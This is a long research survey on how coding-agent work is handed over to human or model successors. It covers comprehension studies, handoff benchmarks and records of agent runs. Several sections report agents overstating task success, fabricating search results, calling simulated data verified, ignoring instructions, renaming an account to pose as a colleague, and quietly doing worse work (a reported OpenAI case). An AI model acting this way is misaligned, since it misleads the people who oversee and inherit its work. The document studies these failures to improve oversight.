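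The choice of inherited work matters more for a handover test. Borg and colleagues handed over only solutions that had passed their acceptance tests, so nobody inherited a half-finished feature or an obviously broken one. Two-thirds of the people assigned to the second phase never submitted a valid solution, and the comparison excludes them. If one kind of code had made more people give up, these results would not show it.

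The code contains some signs of the decay that Naur described. Among the people who extended AI-assisted code, 18 percent introduced an overcomplicated condition, typically by adding a third check to two existing ones, compared with 3 percent of the others. The other group more often passed long lists of simple values around the program, so neither kind of code was clearly worse. One developer had restructured only part of the program and admitted that this would "undoubtedly create problems for whoever comes next". The experiment ended after one handover, so no later developer worked on that code.

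### From assistants to autonomous agents

Borg and colleagues collected their data between October 2024 and January 2025, when AI assistants mostly completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. Participants used GitHub Copilot most often, followed by ChatGPT and the code editor Cursor. The researchers saw no participant give the whole task to an autonomous agent. The developers who first wrote the code generally still chose what to ask for, read the answers and fitted them into the program. The median AI-assisted solution added only 123 lines, compared with 166 without AI.

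Both groups of successors therefore inherited code from somebody who probably had a theory of it, in Naur's sense. An agent that works for days can produce far more code, and perhaps no human has read most of it.

A few participants came closer to this. One let Cline, a tool that can carry out much of a task by itself, do most of the work, and supervised it as one would a new colleague. The result had the highest code health of the first phase, and its tests covered 98 percent of the code. No second-phase participant submitted an extension of it, so the study has no evidence on how well a newcomer could take over the solution most like an agent's work. Another participant's AI-assisted solution added 10,788 lines, most of them comments, tests and a large software library. The person who seems to have inherited it took five and a half hours, but this is only one case, and Borg and colleagues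 describe the person as ambitious, which may have affected the time.

Borg and colleagues say that their results predate coding agents, and it isn't clear whether a takeover would now be harder or easier than those results suggest. Less human involvement in writing the code should make it harder. But today's models write better code, and a successor can ask one to explain an unfamiliar file or review a change, which the second-phase participants could not do.

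### How well people know code that a model wrote for them

Naur's remedy was to ask the people who wrote the software. This works for an agent's project only if the person who directed the agent understands the result. Some researchers use "cognitive debt" for the gap between how well people understand their software and how well they need to understand it for their work.

*The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) measured this gap in 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each participant got three small Java tasks, such as calculating an invoice. They programmed one solution themselves, produced another by chatting with a language model, and only read the description of the third task. The researchers then planted four errors in each of the participant's two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, for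 example by changing a plus to a minus. Participants did not know about this part in advance and had to find the errors without outside help.

Participants found 88.5 percent of the errors in code they had written themselves, 80 percent in code they had produced with the model, and 66.9 percent in unfamiliar code. Adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the time they needed per error was about 33, 42 and 87 seconds, respectively. About one in eight of the places they marked in the unfamiliar code was not an error, compared with roughly one in thirty in the other two programs.

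The unfamiliar code is the condition most like a takeover. Participants missed a third of the errors in one short piece of code, even though they knew what it was meant to do and had strong reason to expect errors. Someone who takes over an agent's project has far more to read and may not suspect that anything is wrong. But a successor could also run and test the code, which these participants could not do, so the figure isn't an estimate of how many errors a successor would miss.

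A model had written the unfamiliar solution for two of the three tasks, so the results are also not a comparison between human and machine code. Participants working with the unfamiliar solution lacked the experience of solving the problem, and that experience seems to have helped a good deal even when a model wrote the code. Part of the benefit came from memory. Participants said they had found 59 percent of the errors in their self-written code because they remembered the original, compared with 34 percent in the code they had produced with the model. Memory would help less after weeks had passed or in a large program.

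On tasks this small, using the model saved participants about ten minutes of programming, and they then needed only 30 seconds longer to search the result for errors. However, they missed more errors, and they did not obviously test the generated code more carefully than their own. Ten said they had checked it only superficially. Participants who used more of the model's code and copied more of the task description into their prompts took longer to find each error. Writing one's own prompts may build understanding, or more careful participants may be more likely both to write their own prompts and to find errors quickly.

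People may understand their code less well after using a coding agent than after using a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues cite an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which 54 students built a website. Those who used an agent scored substantially lower on questions about their own code than those who used a chatbot. Oertel and colleagues also cite other, small experiments with mixed results. In one with 21 people, AI help made no major difference to understanding. In another, 15 people worked faster on an existing program with GitHub Copilot but understood it no better, although those who frequently checked Copilot's work tended to understand more.

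If these results carry over to longer projects, a successor cannot count on the previous human supervisor to explain the agent's work. The supervisor may know what the agent was supposed to do but be unable to say why the code is written the way it is.

### What it takes to finish an agent's change

In August 2025, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimated how much work remained after an agent submitted its work. In METR's *Research Update*, an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The projects' maintainers had needed 1.3 hours per task on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38 percent of the time. METR's staff examined 15 of its submissions by hand and found that the projects could not have accepted any of them without further changes.

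Four of the 15 had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one had a fault in its core function that the maintainers' tests had not caught. A successor who looked only at the test results would have accepted all four.

METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission ready to merge, and 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. Reviewers made these estimates by comparing each submission with the maintainer's finished solution and judging how far apart they were. Nobody carried out or timed the repairs, and the reviewers had not written the solutions themselves. METR describes the estimates as very rough, and the 26-minute estimate is based on only four submissions.

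The 42 minutes is a little over half the time the maintainers needed to do the work from scratch, which suggests that continuing the work is faster than starting again. But a real successor has no finished solution to compare with and must first find out what is missing or wrong. For someone new to the project, this could easily use up the time saved. The figures also come from an early-2025 model and from projects with unusually strict standards for tests and documentation, so they are weak evidence of how much repair an agent's work needs now.

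### How far Naur's pessimism holds

The 75 developers in Borg's second phase extended a stranger's code without speaking to its author, typically in two to three hours. This suggests that newcomers can learn enough from a small program's code to make a working change, which is hard to reconcile with the most pessimistic reading of Naur.

This result is largely compatible with Naur's view. He was writing about large programs, and he said that only some correct changes fit a program's theory. A code health score can detect an overcomplicated condition, but it can't show whether the author had already provided a better place for the change. The compiler in his example also took about ten years to decay, so one extension of a recipe finder is a very short test of his idea.

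The evidence gives much better support to Naur's weaker claim, that newcomers are at a disadvantage because they didn't build the program. Developers take years to become fully productive, and Oertel's participants needed extra time for unfamiliar code, both of which are consistent with this claim. But those participants also came fairly close to their usual performance on code that a model had written with them. A theory in Naur's sense is probably something people can have more or less of, and they seem to gain some of it by directing and checking work as well as by writing it. Someone who stays involved in an agent's run can therefore probably gain some of this understanding, but someone who starts the agent and returns days later has less opportunity to do so.

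None of these experiments tests Naur's advice to start again. Agents may have made starting again more attractive, since they can write a new program quickly while people still need time to understand an old one. But a fresh start discards whatever the first attempt got right.

None of these studies had people new to a project take over an agent's long, unfinished run. Borg's participants inherited finished work, Oertel's read very short programs, and METR's reviewers estimated repairs they did not make. In interviews, developers can describe how they supervise agents but can't report errors they never noticed.

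Such an experiment could also show whether newcomers lack the theory Naur described or just need more time. Every newcomer would get the same number of hours with the same half-finished project, and half of them could question the person who had directed the agent. All would then make several changes in a row. If Naur was right, the two groups might do about equally well on the first change, but those with nobody to ask should fall further behind with each later change.

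## What records of agent runs show about errors and false reports

Until somebody runs such an experiment, records of past runs are the best evidence of what a successor would inherit. Many developers publish their sessions with coding agents, so researchers can compare what an agent reported with what it did. These records cover real projects, but they mostly show errors that somebody noticed.

### How often agents' reports are wrong

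*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) studies sessions that developers of public software projects agreed to contribute to a collection called SWE-chat. It calls a report unfaithful if it contains a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results. In one session, a program kept failing because its database tables were missing. The agent added code to create the tables and reported that they would now exist before the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. The agent reread its code only after the user objected, and found that the code discarded every database command because each one began with a comment.

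To measure how common such claims are, the researchers randomly sampled 500 sessions and took one report from each session that contained any. After they removed reports that were out of scope or unclear, 435 remained. Of these, 162 (37.24 percent) contained at least one unfaithful claim, including 100 that contained more than one.

One author labelled the claims by comparing each report with the conversation and tool records that preceded it, and another author checked the labels. A claim counted as unfaithful only if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and claims with missing evidence stayed unresolved. This standard is fairly cautious, so the true share of unfaithful claims could be higher. Because the second author did not label the reports independently, nobody knows how often two people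 would have agreed. The sessions also come from early adopters who chose to share their work, and the share may differ inside companies.

Yang and colleagues analysed a separate set of 339 claims that the agent admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. They sorted these claims into four slightly overlapping categories.

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
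| Overstated task success | 69.3% | An agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio component for a silent recording without isolating it as the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent called a new version "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old one |

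Many of these claims accompanied real work. The agent that reported "Done" had merged the changes and passed 225 tests, so a successor who checked only the tests would have found nothing wrong. To catch the error, the successor would have had to look in the place where the user expected the changes.

These shares cover only errors that users noticed and agents admitted. A user soon notices when a feature doesn't work, but may never question an explanation of why something failed. Faulty explanations may therefore be more common than their share in the table, and they could easily lead a successor to repair the wrong thing.

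Users needed an average of 4.3 more turns to deal with a challenged claim, and the records show agents spending an average of 12.71 minutes on replies and running commands. The medians were three turns and under six minutes, so a minority of long cases raised the averages. The recorded time understates the human effort because it excludes the pauses before each new user message, when people were presumably reading and thinking. In the to-do example, the agent also had to correct a project status file that contained the wrong number. If nobody had objected, later sessions might have relied on that number.

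The challenged cases came from a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which covers 20,574 sessions from 1,639 projects. A language model searched the sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to something it had done. About 23 percent of these episodes involved an inaccurate report by the agent, and 38 percent involved a violation of explicit instructions.

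Between February 2025 and April 2026, the number of problems per user message fell, but the share of problems involving false reports grew. Part of this growth may be due to more of the later sessions taking place on the command line, where false reports make up a larger share of problems than in code editors. The growth was not statistically significant when Tang and colleagues analyzed command-line and code-editor agents separately.

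Problems also tended to persist from one session to the next. When a session had a problem, the next session in the same project also had one 52 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent after a session without one. Some of these later problems may be faults carried over from the earlier session. But some projects are harder than others and some developers object more often, which would produce the same pattern.

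### Checking reports automatically

Yang and colleagues also built FaithDetector, which uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to check a report against the record of the agent's run up to that point. It picks out each claim it can check, compares it with the record, and returns a verdict with the evidence. It uses the four categories to guide what it looks for. As a baseline, the researchers simply asked the same model whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

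On 2,356 claims from 409 of the sampled reports, FaithDetector caught 87 percent of the unfaithful claims and wrongly flagged about 2 percent of the faithful ones. The simple question caught 60 percent and wrongly flagged 4 percent. In one report, an agent claimed to have built a list with "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user scrolls down, but the list had a "Load more" button. Of the two methods, only FaithDetector caught this error.

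A successor would probably also do better by checking a report claim by claim than by asking whether it seems right overall. But the comparison doesn't show whether the categories or some other part of the procedure made the difference. The detector's scores also depend on the human labels, which Yang and colleagues warn may share some of the detector's errors.

A successor also needs the trajectory to use FaithDetector, which checks only the claims in the report. If an agent swaps the day and month in a column of dates and never mentions the dates, its report can still be entirely faithful. The researchers also did not test whether people make better decisions when they see the detector's warnings.

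### Where faults enter failed runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traces each of 95 failed runs back to the earliest error that led to the failure. Most of these runs come from Who&When, a public collection of runs in which teams of agents failed to answer research questions. In the Who&When runs, the error occurred a median of 18 percent of the way through, so someone who took over at the halfway point would usually have inherited it. Across all 95 runs, 42 percent of the errors were wrong decisions an agent made despite having adequate information. Another 26 percent were fabrications, such as the result of a search that never took place.

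In 72 percent of the runs, evidence contradicting the error appeared in the trajectory before the run failed. In 88 percent of those runs, no agent acted on this evidence. Usually no agent mentioned it, but in 19 runs an agent acknowledged it and carried on. For example, an agent responsible for checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified.

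The 88 percent figure doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, because the collection contains only failed runs. If an agent had noticed the evidence and repaired the error, the run might well have succeeded and so not been in the sample. The same selection helps explain why Wang and colleagues found no run in which an agent fully removed the error after something had flagged a problem.

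The 72 percent figure is more useful for judging what a successor could do. It suggests that a careful reader of the trajectory would often have had enough information to catch the fault, although this is easier for someone who already knows the run failed.

Wang and colleagues also used a language model for the annotation, giving each run to a separate copy of Claude with written instructions and 38 fields to fill in. Claude had to cite a specific step for every event it located in the run, and software checked each record's format. The researchers compared Claude's answers with existing human labels for 88 runs. These labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which is not always the step where the problem began.

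Claude chose the same step as the human labellers in 40 runs, an earlier step in 37 and a later step in 11. An earlier step is compatible with the human label, because a wrong assumption can enter a plan well before an agent acts on it. The researchers checked the 11 runs with later steps by hand and found that in most of them the agent had repaired the error the humans marked, and a different error had caused the failure. This gives some support to the finding that faults enter early. It doesn't test Claude's judgements about contrary evidence, and no human has independently repeated those judgements.

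Claude also judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the fault would alone have prevented the failure in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or a rule about when to stop, so the restored agent would probably have repeated it, though nobody reran the agents to check these judgments.

A successor might do better from the same point, but only if they feel free to question the predecessor's plan. A restart comparison should therefore let people discard that plan as well as the predecessor's files. Otherwise they may repeat the same mistake after restarting.

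Restoring an agent's memory would probably help less in ordinary work than in these runs, because nearly all of them left shared and outside systems unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe a different run, in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restoring the agent's memory would not have changed the account name back, so a successor would have had to find and correct it separately.

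A successor sometimes inherits an answer that no agent produced. In 25 of the 58 Who&When runs by one system, a content filter at the model's provider stopped the agent in charge, and the surrounding software printed a final answer anyway. The researchers found these cases with a simple text search, so the count does not depend on Claude's judgement.

### How developers supervise agents

People could catch some faults while an agent is still working, but the developers in one study rarely watched closely. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of whom worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The developers described setting limits in advance, planning the work with the agent, monitoring it while it ran, and reviewing the result afterwards. They talked most about review and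 did little monitoring, mainly glancing at the agent's activity or noticing when a run took unusually long.

Dhanorkar and colleagues think the developers could do without close monitoring because they gave agents small tasks. Small tasks also made the results easier to review. Working without close monitoring would be riskier on a project that had been running for days. The interviews took place in July and August 2025, so they provide little evidence about how people supervise today's multiday runs.

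Even with small tasks, the developers used shortcuts when they reviewed the work:

- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries for signs of trouble.
- They trusted the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves.

A successor will be tempted to use all four, and the last is especially dangerous for someone new to a project. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the code looked right. Another said of agent-written code, "my understanding of it is very surface level". Others were stricter, and one approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

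In a survey of 21 software engineers reported in *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 13 worried about subtle bugs that pass review, and 12 about losing their understanding of the code. Eleven wanted agents to check in with them at key milestones.

*Large-Scale Study of GitHub Copilot Trajectories* (Sohail, Kurmantayev and colleagues, 2026) examined 7,581 pull requests by GitHub's Copilot agent on the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of a project. In 58 percent of the pull requests, nobody asked the agent for further work after its first attempt. When people did ask, the median was two rounds of feedback and further work.

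The projects rejected over a third of these pull requests, and developers added changes of their own to 38 percent of the accepted ones, so the 58 percent figure isn't the share of tasks that the agent finished alone. Somebody may also have read the code carefully and found nothing to change, which the study would count as no intervention.

Some developers had the agent start again. Sohail and colleagues describe one who assigned the same task to Copilot three times. Copilot used the same unwanted name for part of the program in every attempt, even after the developer changed the task's title to make the right name clear. The developer had to correct it again before accepting the third version. Starting again removes the old files, but a fresh copy of the same model may repeat the mistake.

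### Who repairs agents' changes

After a project accepts an agent's change, whoever takes over the work has to make any repairs. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied how often such repairs were needed, using 6,774 accepted pull requests from five coding agents. Of the 4,505 pull requests they could follow for a full 30 days, 4.5 percent received a later fix that clearly corrected the original change. In the same projects and over the same period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents' changes as for people's.

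This is probably an undercount, because the researchers counted only fixes that edited at least one of the same files within 30 days. They could miss slower repairs and those made elsewhere in the project. A language model decided which later changes were real fixes, and a human reviewer agreed with 90 percent of the fixes it identified in a sample. The pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer agents.

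When an agent's change needed a fix, the same agent opened the fix 69.6 percent of the time, people did so 27.4 percent of the time, and other agents opened the rest. "The same agent" means the same product, such as Copilot, but not necessarily the same session, so many of these fixes may have involved a new session taking over a small piece of an earlier session's work. The records show who submitted each fix but don't show who found the fault. A person may have noticed the problem, worked out the cause and told the agent exactly what to change, so the figures are weak evidence that agents can find faults in inherited work by themselves.

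Takerngsaksiri and colleagues also found that, within the same project, a pull request with ten times as many commits (saved sets of changes) had about six times the odds of needing a fix. Work that took many attempts may deserve a closer look from a successor, even if the final version passes its tests.

### What happens to review when output doubles

Agents can also produce changes faster than people can read them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told staff to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month. The company's total number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many.

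The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. The share with a written human comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. Someone who later took over this code would be less likely to find a colleague who had read it or a written discussion explaining it.

The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Automated review may have caught enough faults to make up for less human attention, or people may have noticed fewer faults because they read less of the code. He and colleagues had no data on production incidents or on how easy the code was to maintain. They treat the result as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that quality held up.

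Some failures may be hard to find in any record. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without disclosing it. A successor could easily mistake such work for a sincere attempt at a difficult task.

Even a complete record shows only one way each project could have gone. If a reviewer approved a faulty change, the record can't show whether a colleague, another model or a fresh copy of the same agent would have caught the fault. To compare them, researchers would have to stop a run partway and give each the same unfinished work.

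## Experiments that interrupt one model and let another resume

Several research groups have run such experiments, with AI models as the successors. In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) compared four kinds of handover record. The title refers to the extra effort a successor spends working out what the predecessor did and why.

### How the experiments work

The tasks come from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of problems that users reported in real open-source projects. Each task comes with tests that the agents can't see, and an agent solves the task if the project passes those tests afterwards. KC and Budathoki drew 75 tasks at random from those with an estimated working time between 15 minutes and four hours. Each experiment then had five steps:

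1. A predecessor, running the model Qwen3.6-27B, starts work on the task.
2. Software stops it at a fixed point. This is either its first change to the program's code, the first test result after such a change, or the first change it makes after a failed test.
3. The software freezes the project's files, which become the checkpoint.
4. A successor receives the original task, an identical copy of the files and one kind of handover record, and works until it considers the task done.
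5. The hidden tests decide whether the task is solved.

All 75 runs reached the first two stopping points, but only 31 reached the third, a change after a failed test, which makes 181 checkpoints. Three successor models each took over from every checkpoint with every kind of record, for 2,172 takeovers in all. Because automatic rules chose the stopping points, the researchers could not pick the moments when notes would help most. The rules use only the predecessor's log, so they would also work on a project whose correct solution nobody knows.

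The successors received one of these records:

- **Files only.** The successor sees the current files and the task, and has to work out the rest.
- **Full trajectory.** The successor also gets the predecessor's complete record up to the interruption.
- **Summary notes.** The predecessor's model writes a short account of the work in free text, based on the log.
- **Structured notes.** The successor gets a form with fixed fields. Software fills in facts such as the changed files, the latest test command and its result. The model adds what it understood, what it did, what remains uncertain, what may need undoing and what to do next.

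The successors were a fresh copy of Qwen, Google's Gemma 4 31B and Mistral's Devstral Small 2 24B. All three are small models that anyone can download, much weaker than the best models of late 2026. The successors were told that the task might be solved, partly solved or wrongly solved. They were also told to treat the record as history, not fact, to check important claims against the files, and to keep existing changes that worked.

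Successors at the same checkpoint inherit identical work, so if a model does better with notes than without them, the difference is due to the notes or to chance.

### What a handover record saves

KC and Budathoki measured effort mainly in events, where an event is an action by the model or a result from a tool. The table shows the share of the 181 takeovers that ended with a solved task, followed by the median number of events.

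| Handover record | Qwen | Gemma | Devstral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files only | 46.4%, 99 events | 42.5%, 49 events | 34.3%, 175 events |
| Full trajectory | 52.5%, 41 events | 49.2%, 21 events | 49.2%, 73 events |
| Summary notes | 51.4%, 53 events | 44.2%, 33 events | 43.6%, 123 events |
| Structured notes | 50.8%, 55 events | 43.6%, 39 events | 44.8%, 125 events |

Having any record cut the median number of events by 20 to 59 percent and the amount of text the successor had to process, measured in prompt tokens, by 42 to 63 percent. Successors with only the files spent much of their effort rereading changed code and repeating tests. Qwen needed a median of 99 events with only the files, close to the 107 that KC and Budathoki report for Qwen as predecessor, which suggests that the files alone saved it little work.

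The median first prompt had 87,000 characters with the full trajectory, against 7,200 in the files-only condition. Qwen still processed only half as much text in total when it had the trajectory, because it needed dozens fewer steps and the software resends the whole session at every step. This advantage may not last on longer projects. The longest first prompt in the study already had 471,000 characters, even though the predecessors had stopped early in fairly short tasks.

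The savings seem real. They were about the same size when Qwen repeated the takeover three times at each of 40 checkpoints. When Gemma and Devstral also served as predecessors, the full trajectory reduced the median number of events in all nine pairings of predecessor and successor.

The savings are probably somewhat smaller than the headline percentages, which compare the median run with a record to the median run without one. KC and Budathoki also paired runs from the same checkpoint, and every headline figure is above the range they then found plausible. For Gemma with structured notes, the headline saving is 20 percent and the range is 1 to 18 percent. The totals also leave out the resources used to write the notes.

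Fewer steps are not always a good sign, because a successor that accepts everything in its notes will also finish sooner by checking less. No kind of record lowered the overall share of tasks solved for any of the three models, which is some reassurance. But that share rose much less consistently than the number of steps fell.

With the full trajectory, Qwen and Gemma each solved 6 to 7 percentage points more tasks, and Devstral solved 15 points more. Notes of either kind added 9 to 11 points for Devstral but only 1 to 5 points for Qwen and Gemma, and chance could explain these smaller gains. Qwen's and Gemma's gains from the full trajectory are uncertain too, because KC and Budathoki made nine comparisons without adjusting for how many they made. Only Devstral's three results would remain statistically significant after the simplest adjustment. The calculation also treats the 181 checkpoints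 as independent, although each task contributed two or three.

### When a successor can pass by doing nothing

The overall shares combine three situations. At 110 checkpoints, the work was unfinished and the hidden tests still failed. At 61, the predecessor had solved the task before the software stopped it. At the other 10, the predecessor had broken something that used to work.

The hidden tests check only the final state of the files, so a successor that starts from solved work and changes nothing will pass. A program that always stopped immediately would pass at 61 of the 181 checkpoints, or 34 percent. Devstral, given only the files, passed at 62.

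| Successor and starting state | Files only | Full trajectory | Summary notes | Structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, unfinished (110) | 26 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| Qwen, already solved (61) | 54 | 57 | 56 | 58 |
| Qwen, newly broken (10) | 4 | 8 | 6 | 5 |
| Gemma, unfinished (110) | 19 | 26 | 17 | 18 |
| Gemma, already solved (61) | 58 | 59 | 60 | 60 |
| Gemma, newly broken (10) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
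| Devstral, unfinished (110) | 15 | 27 | 18 | 23 |
| Devstral, already solved (61) | 47 | 58 | 60 | 57 |
| Devstral, newly broken (10) | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

On unfinished work, successors given only the files solved between 13.6 percent (Devstral) and 23.6 percent (Qwen) of the tasks. With the record that helped each model most, they solved between 23.6 and 28.2 percent, so most takeovers failed regardless of what the successor could read. Gemma did slightly worse with notes than without them, by only one or two tasks.

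These low rates don't show that taking over is harder than working alone. Tasks that a small model can solve easily may already be solved at the checkpoint, so the unfinished tasks include a larger share of hard ones. The same models might also have failed some of these tasks from a clean start, but KC and Budathoki did not include a restart comparison. *The Handoff Tax* (Ganz, Nacson and colleagues, 2026) did include one. For its pair of Claude models, restarting with the stronger model cost less and was more successful than having it continue the weaker model's run.

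The already solved cases are still useful because they measure whether a successor leaves sound work alone. Devstral damaged 14 of the 61 solutions when it had only the files, but only one when it had summary notes. That difference accounts for 13 of the 17 extra tasks it solved with the notes. The notes therefore helped mostly by keeping Devstral from damaging finished work, which the overall gain alone doesn't show.

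The structured notes may have contained information that no predecessor could have known, which complicates the comparison. They include a field that says whether the work still needs completing, in almost the same words that KC and Budathoki use for their starting states, which they determined with the official tests. They say that the software filled in the notes from logs, the frozen files and data about the checkpoint, which doesn't settle whether it also used the test results. The field can't have helped much, though, since successors with structured notes did about as well on solved work as those with summary notes.

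### A bug that two kinds of record helped to fix

One of the tasks concerns pytest, a tool for testing Python code. While a test runs, pytest can record the log messages the code produces. Pytest's *How to manage logging* describes one command that clears the recorded messages and another that looks up the messages from a particular stage, such as the preparation before a test or the test itself. After a programmer cleared the messages, looking up the current stage used to return the old messages and omit any new ones.

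The code that fixed the bug, *Merge pull request #10051 from EmptyRabbit/dev_main*, includes a test that clearing removes the current stage's messages but keeps those from the preparation, and that messages logged later appear as usual. A repair could easily get one of these right and another wrong, so a successor who finds a half-made change needs to know what the predecessor had tested.

KC and Budathoki had fresh copies of Qwen take over this task with each kind of record. Copies given either the full trajectory or the summary notes solved it, while copies given the structured notes or only the files did not. The form for the structured notes had a field for the latest test result, but the completed notes left it unclear whether the predecessor's work had passed. A successor would have had little basis for deciding whether to keep the change, extend it or replace it.

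The ranking differed in two tasks from Sphinx, a documentation generator. In one, only the successor with structured notes succeeded. Its notes described the bug, gave the relevant test and marked the predecessor's partial repair as uncertain. In the other, only the successor with the full trajectory succeeded.

Some of these outcomes may be due to chance, because each comes from a single run. Across all 181 checkpoints, Qwen solved 15 tasks with structured notes that it failed with only the files, but failed 7 with the notes that it solved without them. Still, the cases suggest why no format works best in every case. A form makes the writer cover certain points, but a clue that doesn't fit the fields well can get lost.

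KC and Budathoki also read some of the runs to see how records caused trouble. Short notes sometimes told the overall story but left out the exact test command or warning the successor needed next. Some successors trusted the predecessor's interpretation too much and continued with an unproductive approach. Others, given the full trajectory, spent effort separating useful evidence from dead ends. The researchers do not say how often each of these happened.

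### The cost of the interruption itself

*Handoff Debt* compares one takeover with another, so it can show how much a record helps but not how much the interruption itself set the work back. *ContinuityBench*, from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, adds a baseline in which an agent completes the same tasks without interruption. It tests GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on customer service conversations (tau-bench), everyday apps (AppWorld) and command-line work (TerminalBench). After an interruption, the agent resumes in the live environment with no record, a structured summary, or both the summary and the full history of actions.

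Interruption lowered average task success by about a third, from 41.7 to 28.0 percent. The interrupted and uninterrupted agents worked on the same tasks, so harder tasks can't explain the drop. The lower average probably includes the agents that had no record at all, so a well-documented handover may lower success by less.

The summary alone led to better results than the summary plus the full history in 11 of 18 combinations of benchmark, model and interruption. This is weak evidence that shorter records are better, since 18 tosses of a fair coin produce at least 11 heads about a quarter of the time. But if adding the full history reliably helped, it should have improved results in far more than seven combinations. One failure the researchers identified was "over-steering from richer context", which resembles the excessive trust that KC and Budathoki observed.

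*Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025), by the AI agent company Letta, reports an earlier experiment that found a clearer disadvantage. Letta collected command-line tasks that the weak model GPT-4o mini had failed and had five other models continue from what it left behind. These models did badly with only the files, worse with an added summary, and worst with the full history. Their average success rate was 11.2 percent, compared with 26.3 percent when they started from a clean state, though leaving out the tasks that GPT-4o mini could solve may explain part of this gap.

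By contrast, the full trajectory was usually the most helpful record for KC and Budathoki's successors. This may be because the work they inherited had fewer mistakes to mislead them. They received the beginning of an attempt by a model of roughly their own strength, which in a third of cases had already solved the task. Letta's successors received complete, failed attempts by a much weaker model.

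The best record also depends on which model reads it. Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, gave six models either the end of a conversation or a structured record of the same length. The structured record improved at least one model's result on 536 of 739 tasks that involved continuing earlier work, but it improved all six models' results on only 48. A handover test that uses a single successor model could therefore lead testers to recommend a format that suits only that model.

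### What the hidden tests do not measure

The 10 checkpoints with newly broken code come closest to testing whether a successor can find a predecessor's mistake. With only the files, Qwen repaired four and the other two models none. Structured notes added only one repair for each model, while the full trajectory raised the totals to eight for Qwen and four for each of the others. Ten cases are too few for firm conclusions, but this pattern fits the idea that a trajectory can contain signs of damage that the predecessor's notes leave out.

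Even here, the score doesn't show whether the successor noticed the mistake. It might have rewritten the broken code for some other reason, or found the fault and been unable to repair it. To measure error detection separately, researchers could ask each successor, before it changes anything, what is wrong with the work and compare its answer with a list of known faults.

The instructions also made the successors unusually suspicious. In a real handover, the predecessor may write that everything works, and the successor may have no instruction to doubt it. KC and Budathoki did not plant false claims in the notes or score the notes for accuracy, so their results don't show how many successors would rely on a false claim that was stated confidently.

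Freezing the files makes it easy to run a fair comparison on software projects, but it wouldn't capture everything in other kinds of work. *Do Not Restart* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that has paid an invoice but not yet sent the receipt. Copying the agent's files does not undo the payment, so a successor that starts the task again could pay twice. *ContinuityBench* is closer to this situation because its agents resume in a live environment, where some actions may already have taken effect.

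The inherited work was also small. At the earliest stopping point, the predecessor had changed the program only once, so its successor had little existing work to understand. Many successors could probably have read everything relevant from the beginning. After several days of work, there would be too much for anyone to read quickly, and a good record might matter far more than it did here.

No person took over any of the work in these experiments. People may do better with notes even where the models did better with the full trajectory, because notes are much faster to read. The median prompt with a full trajectory was about 80,000 characters longer than the prompt without a record. A person would need around an hour to read that much extra text, even if it were ordinary prose. Either kind of notes added fewer than 3,000 characters, or about two minutes of reading.

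## When the earlier model's history helps and when it misleads

People who change models partway through a job may start with a cheap model and switch to a stronger one when it gets stuck, or have a strong model work out the difficult part and then leave the rest to a cheaper one. KC and Budathoki used models of roughly similar strength, so their results are of limited help with either switch. Ganz and colleagues tested both and found that the best way to treat the earlier model's history depends on which model is stronger.

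### Switching models in the middle of a coding task

The experiment used two pairs of models: Claude Haiku 4.5 with the stronger Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. The models worked on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the collection KC and Budathoki drew on. Software switched from one model to the other at one of seven points. The earliest came after the number of steps within which the first model finishes 5 percent of tasks of the same difficulty, and the latest after the number within which it finishes half.

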